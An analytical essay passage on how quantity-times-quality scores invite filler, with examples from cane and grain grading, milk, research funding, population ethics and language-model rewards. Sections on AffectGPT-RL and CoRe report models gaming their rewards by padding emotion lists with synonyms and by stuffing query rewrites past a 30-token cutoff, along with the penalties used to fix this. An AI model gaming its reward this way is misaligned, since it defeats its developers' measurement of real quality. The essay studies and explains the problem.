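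The two-thirds split is exact only at a CCS of 12. The next table compares the formula with a flat two-thirds share at every CCS, assuming a sugar price of $450 and leaving out the small constant.

| CCS | Price per tonne with the baseline | Price per tonne with a flat two-thirds share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $0 | $10.80 |
| 6 | $8.10 | $16.20 |
| 8 | $16.20 | $21.60 |
| 12 | $32.40 | $32.40 |
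| 15 | $44.55 | $40.50 |

With the baseline, the miller keeps the same amount of sugar from each tonne of cane, so differences in sugar content change only what the grower receives. This suits the miller, who has to crush every tonne and usually pays to haul it.

Since 2005, growers supplying Mackay Sugar's three mills have received a flat 62.33 percent share of the income from their cane, including income from molasses and electricity as well as sugar. Fiji comes closer to paying by quantity alone. In its *Cane Payment Information*, Fiji Sugar Corporation lists payments per tonne of cane, including a delivery payment of 42.85 Fijian dollars in 2025, and says it expects a quality-based system to make better use of the mills' capacity.

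### What a baseline discourages

A baseline also penalises material that has some value. For example, 40 units of grade 0.25 add 10 points to the plain product, but with a baseline of 0.3 they lower the score by 2, so the producer leaves them out.

Whether that is a loss depends on how much time or money the buyer spends handling each unit. If reading a paragraph takes time worth 0.3 points, a paragraph of grade 0.25 isn't worth including, and a baseline of 0.3 only deducts the reader's time from the writer's score. If the time is worth 0.1 points, the same baseline keeps out paragraphs graded between 0.1 and 0.3 that would have been worth reading. Shalloo and colleagues apply this logic to milk. They argue that the charge per litre should cover only the costs that depend on volume, which they put at about 4 cents, and not the full processing cost of 5.92 cents.

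A producer whose average quality is below the baseline scores best by producing nothing. With a baseline of 0.3, 100 units of quality 0.25 score −5 and 200 units score −10, while producing nothing scores 0. An experienced producer can respond by raising quality, but a beginner may have no way to start. The same can happen when training a language model. If most of its early sentences fall below the baseline, shorter answers earn higher rewards, and the model may learn to say almost nothing before it learns to write better sentences. OCRia-1 avoided a similar result by using a gate for outputs that were too short. In population ethics, critical-level theories subtract a baseline from the welfare of each life and so count some lives worth living as a loss.

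Setting a minimum total of zero protects weak producers from a negative score, but it also leaves them without guidance. Stocks of grade 0.05 and grade 0.25 both score 0, so a producer gains nothing by improving from the first to the second and loses nothing by adding filler.

A baseline also increases the percentage a producer gains when quality is overstated. If a scorer rates the original stock at 0.88 instead of 0.80, the plain product rises from 80 to 88, or 10 percent. With the baseline of 0.3, the score rises from 50 to 58, or 16 percent. In general, the baseline multiplies the percentage gain by g / (g − b), which is 1.6 here and 1.5 for cane with a CCS of 12. Producers near the baseline gain the most in percentage terms. At a true grade of 0.35, overstating quality by a tenth raises the score by 70 percent. A baseline also deters filler only if grading is accurate, because adding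 grade 0.2 filler raises the score if the scorer rates it above 0.3. Milk sellers in China exploited a weakness of this kind when they added melamine to diluted milk to raise its protein reading.

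## Curved weights and caps on quantity

A baseline takes the same amount off every unit, whoever delivers it. A designer can also leave the zero of the scale alone and bend the product instead, for example by squaring the average quality so that a drop in quality costs more, or by taking the square root of the quantity so that bulk counts for less. All such scores have the form

score = h(Q) × f(g)

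where h turns the quantity Q into points and f does the same for the average quality g.

*Citation indices and dimensional homogeneity* (2017) discusses a score of this kind for researchers, which Prathap proposed in 2011. It multiplies the number of papers by the square of the average number of citations per paper. If two researchers have the same total citations, the one with fewer papers scores higher. Someone with 10 papers and an average of 20 citations scores 10 × 20² = 4,000. An eleventh paper with 5 citations raises total citations from 200 to 205 but lowers the score to about 3,820. An eleventh paper with 15 citations raises the score to about 4,200, even though it is also below the average of 20.

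### Finding the break-even grade

The line between those two papers depends on how steeply h and f rise. Economists measure steepness by elasticity, the percentage by which a function's value changes when its input grows by 1 percent. The elasticity of any power is its exponent, so when Q grows by 1 percent, Q² grows by about 2 percent and √Q by about 0.5 percent. Let η be the elasticity of h and ε the elasticity of f.

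Suppose someone adds 1 unit of grade x to the stock of 100. Quantity grows by 1 percent, so h grows by η percent. Average quality falls by about a hundredth of the gap g − x, which is (g − x) / g percent of its value, so f falls by ε times that percentage. The score stays the same when the gain equals the loss:

η = ε × (g − x) / g

Solving for x gives

break-even grade = g × (1 − η / ε)

If quality is squared and the filler has a grade of 0.2, the added quantity raises the score by 1 percent and the lower average quality reduces it by 2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 1.5 percent. The score should therefore fall by half a percent, which matches the actual drop from 64 to about 63.7.

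The next table applies the formula to the stock at grade 0.8. The last two columns show the score before and after someone adds 50 units of the filler.

| Score | η | ε | Break-even grade | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q × g | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| Q × g² | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 64 | 54 |
| √Q × g | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 8 | 7.3 |
| g alone | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Q × √g | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 89.4 | 116.2 |

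If the score is the average alone, anything below the average lowers it, and a producer does best by keeping only one excellent unit. If the score is instead quantity times the square root of average quality, the break-even grade drops below zero, so even some harmful material raises the score. Adding ten units of grade −0.5, such as false statements that undo some of the good an answer does, raises it from 89.4 to 90.8.

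Squaring quality (Q × g²) and taking the square root of quantity (√Q × g) give the same break-even grade and rank any two stocks in the same order, because the first score is the square of the second. But doubling the stock at grade 0.8 doubles the first score and raises the second by only 41 percent, so a producer paid by the point has less reason to make extra good units under the second.

The formula also works for a baseline b. The elasticity of g − b is g / (g − b), so the break-even grade is b, whatever the producer's average. With squared quality, the break-even grade is half the producer's average. For example, a unit of grade 0.3 lowers the score of a producer who averages 0.8 but raises the score of one who averages 0.5. Squaring therefore sets the highest break-even grade for the best producers and a lower one as a producer's stock gets worse.

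### Adding filler in bulk

The formula holds only for small additions, because filler lowers the average and the break-even grade falls with it. Here is the squared-quality score as someone keeps adding filler of grade 0.2:

| Filler added | Average quality | Break-even grade | Q × g² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 64.0 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 54.0 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 48.0 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 51.2 |
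| 800 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 64.0 |
| 1,600 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 94.1 |

At 200 units, the break-even grade falls to the filler's own grade, and adding more filler beyond that point raises the score. The score returns to its starting value at 800 units, so any amount above 800 gives a net gain. The sum of quantity and quality had the same dip and recovery.

A steeper curve raises the threshold. With cubed quality, the filler brings a net gain only above about 5,350 units, and with the fourth power only above about 24,300. But no power removes the threshold, and neither does any other curve f that is positive at the filler's grade x and never falls as quality rises, provided that h has no upper bound. However much filler someone adds, the average stays above x, because the better original units are still in the stock. The quality factor therefore never drops below f(x), and the score is at least h(Q)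 × f(x). Since h has no upper bound, enough filler makes this larger than the original score.

For squared quality, f(0.2) is 0.04, so by this argument the score must be higher once the total quantity passes 64 / 0.04 = 1,600 units. The score recovers earlier, at a total of 900 units, because the average quality is then still noticeably above 0.2.

The threshold is also lower for writers who start with less good material. Under squared quality, this filler raises the score only when there are more than eight units of it for each unit of grade 0.8 material. The threshold is 800 units for a writer with 100 good units, but only 40 for a writer with 5 and 8 for a writer with 1.

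### Logarithms and caps

Some rewards for factual answers count facts on a logarithmic scale, which grows so slowly that it can look like an upper limit. The score ln(1 + Q) × g, for example, gives the original stock 3.69. Adding filler of grade 0.2 lowers the score at first, and the score recovers only when the stock reaches about 104 million units, which is practically impossible for a chatbot's answer. With better filler the score recovers much sooner, after about 1,000 added units at grade 0.5 and about 73 at grade 0.6.

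The logarithm also removes most of the reward for good material. Increasing the good stock tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 units, raises the score by only 50 percent. Unlike with a power, the break-even grade depends on the unit of measurement. It is 0.63 if the 100 units are tonnes, but 0.73 if the scorer enters the same stock as 100,000 kilograms. For text, a logarithm of the number of words is stricter than a logarithm of the number of paragraphs, and a designer may well choose between them without noticing the difference.

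A hard cap does stop the growth. Under the score

min(Q, C) × g

quantity above C earns nothing, while the scorer still averages quality over the whole stock. Above the cap η is 0, so the break-even grade equals the average, and filler can only lower the score. Below the cap, the plain product still applies. With a cap of 150, the owner of 100 good units adds 50 units of filler, raises the score from 80 to 90 and stops. Someone with only 20 good units adds 130 units of filler and goes from 16 to 42. The cap keeps filler out completely only if the producer can fill it with good material.

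Combining a cap with squared quality reduces the incentive to pad, but again mostly for large producers. With a cap of 500 units, padding can't bring the stock of 100 good units a net gain, because the gain would begin only at a total of 900. For a stock of 20 good units, it begins at 180, which is below the cap.

Lowering the cap will eventually cut into good work. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared several ways of shortening a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. With ordinary GRPO, the model scored 41.0 on the 2024 AIME problems and used an average of 12,885 tokens per answer. Training with a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens cut the average to 3,419 tokens and the score to 32.5, while a limit of about 8,000 gave a score of 34.8. On MATH500, an easier set where answers under ordinary GRPO were less than half as long,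 both limits changed the score by less than one point.

Their own method has no fixed limit. It multiplies the reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length of the group)

where α sets the strength and the group consists of the model's answers to the same problem. Hard problems draw longer answers, so they get more room. The model trained this way scored 44.0 on the AIME problems with 8,760 tokens per answer, better than ordinary training on both counts. But the factor compares answers only with one another. An answer of average length always keeps the same share of its reward, 1 / (1 + α), so if every answer in a group grows by half, the factor stays exactly as it was. The pressure towards brevity comes from the differences within the group.

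### Delivering the filler separately

So far the scorer has judged the whole stock as one lot, but a buyer could instead score each delivery separately and add up the results. Mixing 50 units of filler into the stock lowers the squared-quality score from 64 to 54. Scoring the same units as a separate delivery adds 50 × 0.2² = 2, which raises the total from 64 to 66. The total no longer falls because the filler doesn't reduce the average quality applied to the good units.

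A curved weight on quantity fails in a similar way, because a producer can split the stock into smaller lots. Under √Q × g, the 100 good units score 8 as one lot, 16 as four lots of 25, and 80 as 100 lots of one. Splitting into single units therefore cancels the effect of the square root, and each unit of filler adds 0.2, as it would under Q × g. A cap on each lot fails too, since a producer who reaches it can start a new lot. If the square root is applied to quality instead, mixing the stock and the filler raises their total score from 111.8 to 116.2.

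The buyer can prevent this by pooling everything from one producer, but then the producer has a reason to deliver under a second name. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies this problem for Bitcoin, where anyone can open as many accounts as they like. Miners use computing power to search for the solution to a puzzle, and the network rewards whoever finds it first, so each miner's expected share of the rewards is proportional to the computing power they contribute.

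Suppose shares of the reward were proportional to the square root of computing power. Two miners with 100 units each would then expect half the reward apiece. If one split into four accounts of 25 units, their combined weight would be 4 × 5 = 20 against the other miner's 10, so that miner would expect two thirds. Making shares proportional to the square of computing power rewards merging instead. Three equal miners would expect a third each, but two of them acting as one would expect four fifths. Chen and colleagues proved that, among rules that treat all accounts alike and pay out the whole reward, only the proportional rule discourages both splitting and merging. They assumed that miners care only about their expected reward. If miners dislike risk, no rule that pays anything can discourage both.

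Bitcoin's rewards don't use a quality score, but a similar argument settles the question for scores that use one. Suppose a score depends only on the total quantity Q and the plain product T = Q × g. Suppose also that scoring lots separately and adding the results always gives the same total as scoring them together. With grades from 0 to 1, every stock has the same Q and T as a stock of T perfect units and Q − T worthless ones, so the two must get the same score. For example, the original stock must score the same as 80 perfect units and 20 worthless ones.

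That mixture can be scored as two lots, one perfect and one worthless. Twice as many perfect units must earn twice as many points, because they could arrive as two equal lots. The same holds for any other multiple, provided that the score doesn't jump about erratically as the amount changes. Each perfect unit therefore earns a fixed number of points, p, and each worthless unit a fixed number, w. The score is p × T + w × (Q − T), and since T = Q × g, this equals

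(p − w) × Q × (g − b), where b = −w / (p − w)

This is the plain product with a baseline b, multiplied by a constant. The baseline is 0 if worthless units add nothing to the score, positive if they subtract from it, and negative if they add to it, as on a scale that starts at one star. If p and w are equal, quality doesn't matter and the score is a multiple of the quantity. No curve or cap on these totals passes the test.

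A scorer who looks at each unit's grade can also square the grades before adding them up. The stock then scores 64 and the 50 units of filler add 2, regardless of how the units are grouped into lots, as long as the units themselves stay the same. But squaring is equivalent to regrading the filler from 0.2 to 0.04, which is still above zero, so adding filler again raises the score.

Curved weights therefore deter filler only if the scorer decides what counts as one lot. The scorer usually does when a language model is being trained, because the reward applies to a whole answer.

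### Emotion words that cost nothing

Developers who multiply a language model's reward by a length factor usually make the factor smaller for longer answers. Its elasticity η is then negative, so the break-even grade is above the average. With η = −1 and ε = 1, new material must have a grade more than twice the existing average to raise the score.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such factors for a model that lists words for the emotions in a video clip. The quality score compares this list with a reference list written by people. Since "happy" and "joyful" mean much the same, the scorer first groups synonyms and related emotions. It then combines precision, the share of the model's groups that are in the reference list, with recall, the share of the reference groups that are in the model's list.

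Sorting the words into groups let the model add some filler without lowering its precision. If it has already written "happy", it can add "joyful" without changing its precision, because both words belong to the same group, and every additional word is another chance to match the reference. The trained model did produce long lists full of near-repetitions.

Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by each of three penalties. Let n be the number of words in the answer and n* the number in the reference. All three penalties equal 1 as long as n is no larger than n*. For a reference of four words, they give these values:

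| Words in the answer | 1 / (n − n* + 1) | n* / n | log n* / log n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The penalty in the last column is usually the mildest, but it is the harshest when the reference is one word long, because log 1 is 0 and so a second word reduces the reward to zero.

Each penalty stopped the overlong lists. On the test clips, the models trained with them scored 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05, in column order, and a model trained without a penalty scored 68.39. The differences between the penalties are small, and over three runs the second and third averaged 68.05 and 68.00. Lian and colleagues advise against the first because it made the reward deteriorate. This may be because one surplus word halves the reward.

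The model without a penalty scores 0.3 points higher, but this lead is hard to interpret. The test uses the same score as the training, so it also doesn't penalize a list padded with synonyms, and some of the lead may come from making more guesses.

### Search queries cut off at 30 tokens

A cap can also hide filler from the scorer. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, built at TikTok, that rewrites queries for a short-video search engine. When someone types a vague query after just watching a video, the model uses the video to write a more specific one. The search engine's own relevance model rates how well a video matches a query, and these ratings determine the reward. Leaving out some details, the reward is the rewrite's average relevance to videos that users clicked, divided by its average relevance to videos they ignored.

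The system capped every rewrite at 30 tokens. During a pilot, the rewrites slowly grew longer over the weeks and the share that hit the cap rose sharply, while the reward kept improving. A separate monitor of length and cut-offs flagged the problem.

Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to append phrases covering several things the user might have meant. This padding raised the top of the fraction more than the bottom because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared words with a video, and the clicked videos covered more of these meanings than the ignored ones.

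The other cause was the cap. The relevance model received only the first 30 tokens, so a rewrite that would have continued for another 30 got the same reward as one that stopped there. Under the capped product min(Q, C) × g, excess material adds nothing to the quantity term but still lowers the average quality. Here the system discarded the excess before scoring quality, so the excess didn't reduce the reward.

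The repair multiplies the reward by two more factors. For a rewrite of L tokens, the first is

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05

and the second is 0.98 if the cap cut the rewrite off, and 1 otherwise. Above 25 tokens the elasticity of the first factor is only −0.05. A rewrite that runs into the cap loses less than 1 percent through its length and 2 percent through the cut-off, so it keeps about 97 percent of its reward.

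Such a small penalty can work because the training method depends mainly on how the rewrites rank by reward. For each query, it samples 30 rewrites and usually trains the model to prefer the two with the highest rewards to the two with the lowest, as long as the gap is large enough. If many rewrites have almost the same reward, a 3 percent penalty can decide which ones rank highest, and this effect is repeated across millions of queries.

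To test the repair, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The rise in the reward is weak evidence of better rewrites, because the reported reward includes the penalty and the drop in cut-offs alone could account for a rise of about that size. Relevance to clicked videos, which doesn't include the penalty, rose by 5 percent. But this is one comparison on one week of data, and more than a third of the rewrites still hit the cap.

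The company retrains the model every week. A new version replaces the old one only if it earns a higher reward and stays within set bounds on length, cut-offs and two measures of how predictable its wording is. Over five months, 4 of 20 new versions failed, three of them only because they broke those bounds.

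## Pass marks and grade steps

The bounds in that weekly check are pass-or-fail, unlike a curve or a cap. A new version passes if it is anywhere inside them and fails if it is even slightly outside, however high its reward. Designers often treat quality the same way by setting a pass mark. Material below the mark earns nothing, and material above it earns full credit for its quantity.

How much filler passes depends on whether the scorer applies the pass mark to the average quality of a whole lot or to the grade of each item in it.

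### A mark for the whole lot

Suppose a lot earns one point per unit if its average quality is at least 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The stock of 100 units at grade 0.8 earns 100 points. Its owner can now add filler until the average falls to the mark. With Q units of average quality g, a pass mark t and m units of filler of grade h, the lot passes as long as

(Q × g + m × h) / (Q + m) ≥ t

Solving for m gives the most filler that fits:

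m = Q × (g − t) / (t − h)

For filler of grade 0.2, this is 100 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 100 units. The lot then holds 200 units with an average grade of exactly 0.5 and earns 200 points, so the filler doubles the score. Under the plain product, the same filler would raise the score by a quarter, from 80 to 100.

The numerator, Q × (g − t), is the score the stock would get with a baseline of t. Here it is 30, the total by which the good units exceed the mark, and each unit of filler uses up 0.3 of it. With a baseline, the producer loses 0.3 points for each unit of filler, whereas with a pass mark the producer loses nothing until the whole 30 is used up and then loses the entire score.

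The table gives the number of units that fit into the stock for several marks and kinds of filler.

| Pass mark | Filler of grade 0 | Filler of grade 0.2 | Filler of grade 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 20 | 33 |

Even worthless material increases the reward, which it never did under the plain product with a true zero. Harmful material can increase it too, since 30 units of grade −0.5 can be added without pulling the average below a mark of 0.5. A higher mark leaves less room for such material, but an honest producer whose average falls just short of it gets nothing.

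An average over the whole lot also hides where the filler is. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reviewed 271 logs of ships loading American grain. In about 40 percent of the logs, some of the grain was below the grade on the inspection certificate, and this grain made up as much as 24 percent of a shipment. A buyer who takes the whole cargo can mix it, but one who takes only part of it may get the low-grade grain.

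### A mark for each item

If each unit has to reach 0.5 on its own, the good units still earn 100 points and separate filler earns nothing. But a producer who can mix the material can combine one unit of grade 0.8 with one of grade 0.2 to make two units of grade 0.5, and both pass. Mixing the whole stock this way earns 200 points again, so with free mixing, a pass mark for each item allows exactly as much filler as a pass mark for the whole lot.

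Text is harder to mix than grain, ore or milk, but easier to mix than eggs. A writer can't average two sentences, but can put a weak claim and a strong one in the same sentence, and a scorer who marks whole sentences may pass both.

An item mark also gives no credit for quality above it. Suppose the mark is 0.5, each unit that passes earns one point, and a unit costs 50 cents to make at grade 0.8 or 30 cents at grade 0.5. A producer with €50 can earn 100 points at grade 0.8 or 166 at grade 0.5, so the producer does best by lowering quality to the mark, even without adding filler. Improving a unit from 0.1 to 0.4 earns nothing, while improving it from 0.49 to 0.5 earns a full point.

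### Several grades

Most graded markets have more than one pass mark. Suppose a buyer pays 0.75 points per unit for a lot with an average grade of at least 0.75, 0.5 for one averaging at least 0.5, 0.25 for one averaging at least 0.25, and nothing for a lot averaging less than 0.25. The producer again adds filler of grade 0.2 to the stock.

| Filler added | Average quality | Points per unit | Score | Quantity × average quality |
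| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.75 | 75 | 80 |
| 9 | 0.750 | 0.75 | 82 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.50 | 55 | 82 |
| 50 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 75 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 0.499 | 0.25 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,100 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 300 | 300 |

The stepped score equals the plain product when quality is exactly on a step and is lower everywhere else. A producer between two steps gets no credit for the quality above the lower one. Someone a little above a step can add filler until quality drops to it, and someone a little below has a lot to gain from a small improvement. Both end up just above the step, so batches cluster there even if the raw material varies smoothly.

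The tenth unit of filler loses the producer 27 points, but a producer who adds filler in bulk can make up the loss, as with the sum and the squared average.

### Corn at the 3 percent line

American corn has five numbered grades. U.S. Grains Council's *2024/2025 Corn Export Cargo Quality Report* (2025) lists their limits, of which these are the main ones:

| Grade | Minimum pounds per bushel | Maximum damaged kernels | Maximum broken corn and foreign material |
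| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No. 1 | 56 | 3% | 2% |
| No. 2 | 54 | 5% | 3% |
| No. 3 | 52 | 7% | 4% |
| No. 4 | 49 | 10% | 5% |
| No. 5 | 46 | 15% | 7% |

Broken corn and foreign material means small kernel fragments, weed seeds, dust and other matter. *Enhancing the Quality of U.S. Grain for International Trade* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1989), which the US Congress commissioned after complaints from foreign buyers, is the most thorough account of how these limits affect the trade. Buyers usually paid the top price for No. 2 corn, which could contain up to 3 percent broken corn and foreign material, so a shipment with less was "a lost profit opportunity". This gave farmers a reason to deliver corn at 3 percent, and gave the owners of grain elevators, the storage and loading facilities between farm and ship, a reason to clean or blend to the same figure.

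The blending formula works for percentages of defects as well as for grades. An elevator with 1,000 tonnes of corn containing 1 percent broken corn and foreign material can add 1,000 tonnes containing 5 percent and have 2,000 tonnes at 3 percent. On this factor, the added corn was No. 4, but it now sells as No. 2. If the elevator adds pure broken corn and foreign material instead, it can add only about 21 tonnes before the mix exceeds 3 percent.

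Grading on several factors adds to the opportunity because the worst factor determines the grade. Corn weighing 53 pounds a bushel is No. 3 however clean it is, so its owner can let broken corn rise to 4 percent and damage to 7 percent without lowering the grade. Wheat also has a combined limit, which restricts this. No. 2 wheat may contain up to 4 percent damaged kernels, 1 percent foreign material and 5 percent shrunken and broken kernels, but the three together may not exceed 5 percent.

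Exported corn is close to the No. 2 grade's 3 percent limit on broken corn and foreign material. In 2024/25, this material averaged 0.6 percent at harvest and 2.5 percent at export, and 88.5 percent of export samples were within the limit, according to the U.S. Grains Council. The averages for 2025/26 were 0.3 and 2.4 percent (AgriNews, 2026). We would expect an average slightly inside the limit if sellers aim for it and leave a margin for sampling error.

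The Grains Council attributes the increase to handling, since kernels break every time someone drops or moves them, so the increase doesn't prove that elevators are blending. In 2024/25, damage averaged 1.8 percent, against a limit of 5, and corn weighed 58.3 pounds a bushel, against a minimum of 54. If elevators had blended down on every factor, these figures should have been closer to their limits too. More likely, breakage pushes corn towards the limit and elevators clean it only enough to pass.

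That decision is easier to see in soybeans. In *Economic Implications of Cleaning Soybeans in the United States* (1996), Lin reported that foreign material rose from 1.3 percent at harvest to 1.8 percent on arrival at export elevators. The limit for No. 2 soybeans, which made up 92 percent of the trade, was 2 percent. Over 90 percent of the cost of cleaning at export elevators was lost weight, because elevators could no longer sell the weed seeds and dirt they removed as soybeans.

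Lin's calculations don't support cleaning American soybeans just to match Argentina's, which averaged only 0.48 percent foreign material in the 1980s. Cleaning all American export soybeans further would have cost at least $26 million a year more than it was worth within the United States. A stricter limit for grade No. 2 might not have produced cleaner beans either, since buyers unwilling to pay for them could have switched to No. 3.

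### Putting the dust back

A grain elevator whose grain is cleaner than it needs to be can add back some of the material it removed. People have complained about such practices since at least 1912, when a US Senate report described "an enormous system of mixing or adulteration of grain". In 1986 Representative Byron Dorgan told Congress that the system encouraged sellers to add dockage back into wheat. Dockage is material, mostly not wheat, that cleaning easily removes, and buyers generally deduct its weight before they pay.

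Rounding created steps even within that deduction. Inspectors used to round the dockage in wheat down to the nearest half percent, so wheat with 0.99 percent dockage was certified as 0.5 percent. The GAO found that true dockage could exceed the certified figure by up to 0.49 percentage points. On a shipment of 50,000 tonnes, a buyer could therefore pay the wheat price for 245 tonnes of dockage. Inspectors later switched to rounding to the nearest tenth. The Office of Technology Assessment credits this change with removing the incentive to blend to just below a half-percent line, although steps of a tenth of a percent remain.

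Congress passed the Grain Quality Improvement Act in 1986, and federal rules now forbid anyone to "recombine or add dockage or foreign material to any grain" (LegalFix, *Prohibited grain handling practices*). At export elevators, the ban covers dust, including floor sweepings. Until the end of 1987, a temporary exception let these elevators put back dockage and foreign material, but not dust, while loading a ship, if the purpose was to make the cargo uniform (FindLaw, *Prohibited grain handling practices*).

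The ban applies only to filler that an elevator adds separately. An elevator may still blend clean corn with dirty corn that contains the same dust and fragments, which gives the same average amount. The ban may even discourage cleaning beyond the limit, because the elevator can no longer add the material back. Enforcing the ban requires checking how grain is handled as well as the grain itself. A Federal Grain Inspection Service directive tells staff to watch operations during facility tours and check places where material could be diverted.

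### Water at the price of wheat

Water is a cheaper filler than dust and harder to trace. Moisture stopped being a grading factor for wheat in 1934 and for corn and soybeans in 1985, so slightly wetter grain keeps its grade. Some grain elevator operators sprayed water on grain and said they did it to keep down dust, which can explode.

According to the Federal Grain Inspection Service's *Prohibition on Adding Water to Grain* (1994), spraying 0.3 percent water onto 50,000 tonnes of wheat adds 150 tonnes, which at $128 a tonne earns the exporter over $19,000 if none of the water evaporates. For a shipload of soybeans, the agency put the cost of the water at $76 and the gain at about $21,500. The acting inspector general of the Department of Agriculture reported that most elevators that added water did so more to increase weight than to control dust.

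No test could distinguish added water from the moisture already in the grain, so inspectors could not limit the practice by testing. Several large grain companies and other respondents also warned that a permit system would force competitors to add water too. Only three of 63 export elevators were spraying water directly on grain to control dust, but an elevator with thin margins would find it hard to ignore a rival's 0.3 percent gain in weight. The agency banned the practice from February 1995, with exceptions for milling, malting and similar processing.

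Lowell Hill, an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois, proposed that buyers instead pay for dry matter, which is the weight of the grain times the share that isn't water. Sellers would then earn nothing by adding water, just as farmers earn nothing by watering down milk when dairies pay for its fat. The Federal Grain Inspection Service liked the idea but had no authority to require it.

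### Smoother prices and earlier refusals

Paying by a continuous scale would remove the steps for other defects as well. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a discount starting from zero on each factor creates the best incentives, but it raised a practical objection. With numbered grades, traders can sell millions of bushels in a telephone call, and one buyer's No. 2 corn can replace another's. If every contract specified its own levels, elevators would have to keep more lots apart and buyers would find unwanted cargoes harder to resell. Narrower grades are a compromise, but they work only if the tests are precise enough to distinguish them.

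Even a continuous price leaves filler profitable if the discount for dirt is smaller than what the extra weight earns.

Other exporting countries removed poor grain before pooling. In the 1980s, Argentine buyers rejected grain below a minimum quality at the first point of sale, and Australia sent substandard wheat to the animal feed market. American elevators accepted grain of every quality, with discounts for poorer grain, and then had to blend a wide range of qualities to produce a uniform cargo. A minimum quality at the first sale is a pass mark for each item, applied before pooling. If it is as strict as the limit for the exported lot, no accepted load is poor enough to count as filler, though a farmer can still mix good and poor grain before delivering it.

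### Research that earns nothing

Universities in England receive a large research grant under a formula that gives low-rated work no weight. The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment last completed in 2021, rates research on a scale of up to four stars. According to UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide*, which UK Research and Innovation publishes for university finance offices, each subject area at a university gets

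quality score = 4 × share of four-star research + 1 × share of three-star research

The funder multiplies this score by the number of research staff, then adjusts for the cost of the subject and for a London location. Research rated one or two stars earns nothing. The grant for 2026–27 is £1,327 million, according to UKRI (2026).

Suppose a department has 20 researchers, and 40 percent of its publications get four stars, 40 percent get three and 20 percent get two. Its quality score is 2.0, and multiplying by the number of researchers gives 40. It then hires five more researchers whose publications all get two stars. If everyone contributes equally, the four-star and three-star shares fall to 32 percent each and the quality score falls to 1.6. The total is still 25 × 1.6 = 40, so the two-star work has no effect on it, just as grade 0 material has none under the plain product.

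But publications determine only 60 percent of the money. Another 25 percent depends on the research's impact outside universities and 15 percent on the research environment, and the formula multiplies those ratings by the same number of staff. If the department's ratings for impact and environment stay the same, its scores for both rise by a quarter. A department whose money had come from the three parts in those proportions would receive about 10 percent more. The zero weight means low-rated publications bring in nothing under the publications part, but the people who wrote them still count as volume in the other two.

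The steps are also uneven. Raising a publication from one star to two earns nothing, from two to three earns one point, and from three to four earns another three. A university that cares only about this grant should put its effort into work that might just reach four stars. It has no reason to improve its weakest work unless that work could reach three stars.

Research England, the part of UKRI that distributes the grant, is reviewing the formula. Modelling reported in Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3* outputs* (2025) suggests that ending payment for three-star research would bring the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, about £50 million more a year. Universities therefore have a strong interest in where the cutoff falls, but this doesn't show that they have changed their research in response to the present one. Evidence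 of such a change would be hard to interpret, because a university that drops its two-star projects may want the money or the reputation that comes with higher ratings.

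## Whether low-grade bulk ought to count: the same formulas in population ethics

England's research funder decided that two-star work should earn nothing, and Irish dairies decided what to charge for a litre of thin milk. Buyers like these can decide from their own needs whether a lot of poor material is worth as much as a little good material. Philosophers have argued over a version of this question that no buyer can settle, in which people are the units and welfare is the grade. In their field, population ethics, they ask which of two possible worlds is better when different numbers of people live in them.

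Welfare here means how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. A neutral life has zero welfare. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) describes a neutral life as one that is as good as a life without any experiences. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below zero are not.

With n for the number of people and μ for their average welfare, the main views use these formulas:

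| View | Value of a population | Critical level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | n × μ | 0 |
| Average | μ | μ |
| Critical-level | n × (μ − α) | α |
| Variable-value | f(n) × μ, where f levels off | a share of μ that grows with n |

The critical level is the break-even grade under another name.

### Total welfare and the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view ranks populations by their total welfare. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, so the total view ranks them below 900 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. More generally, for any large population with excellent lives, it ranks some much larger population higher, even though that population's lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, borrows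 Parfit's picture of lives barely worth living, with assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

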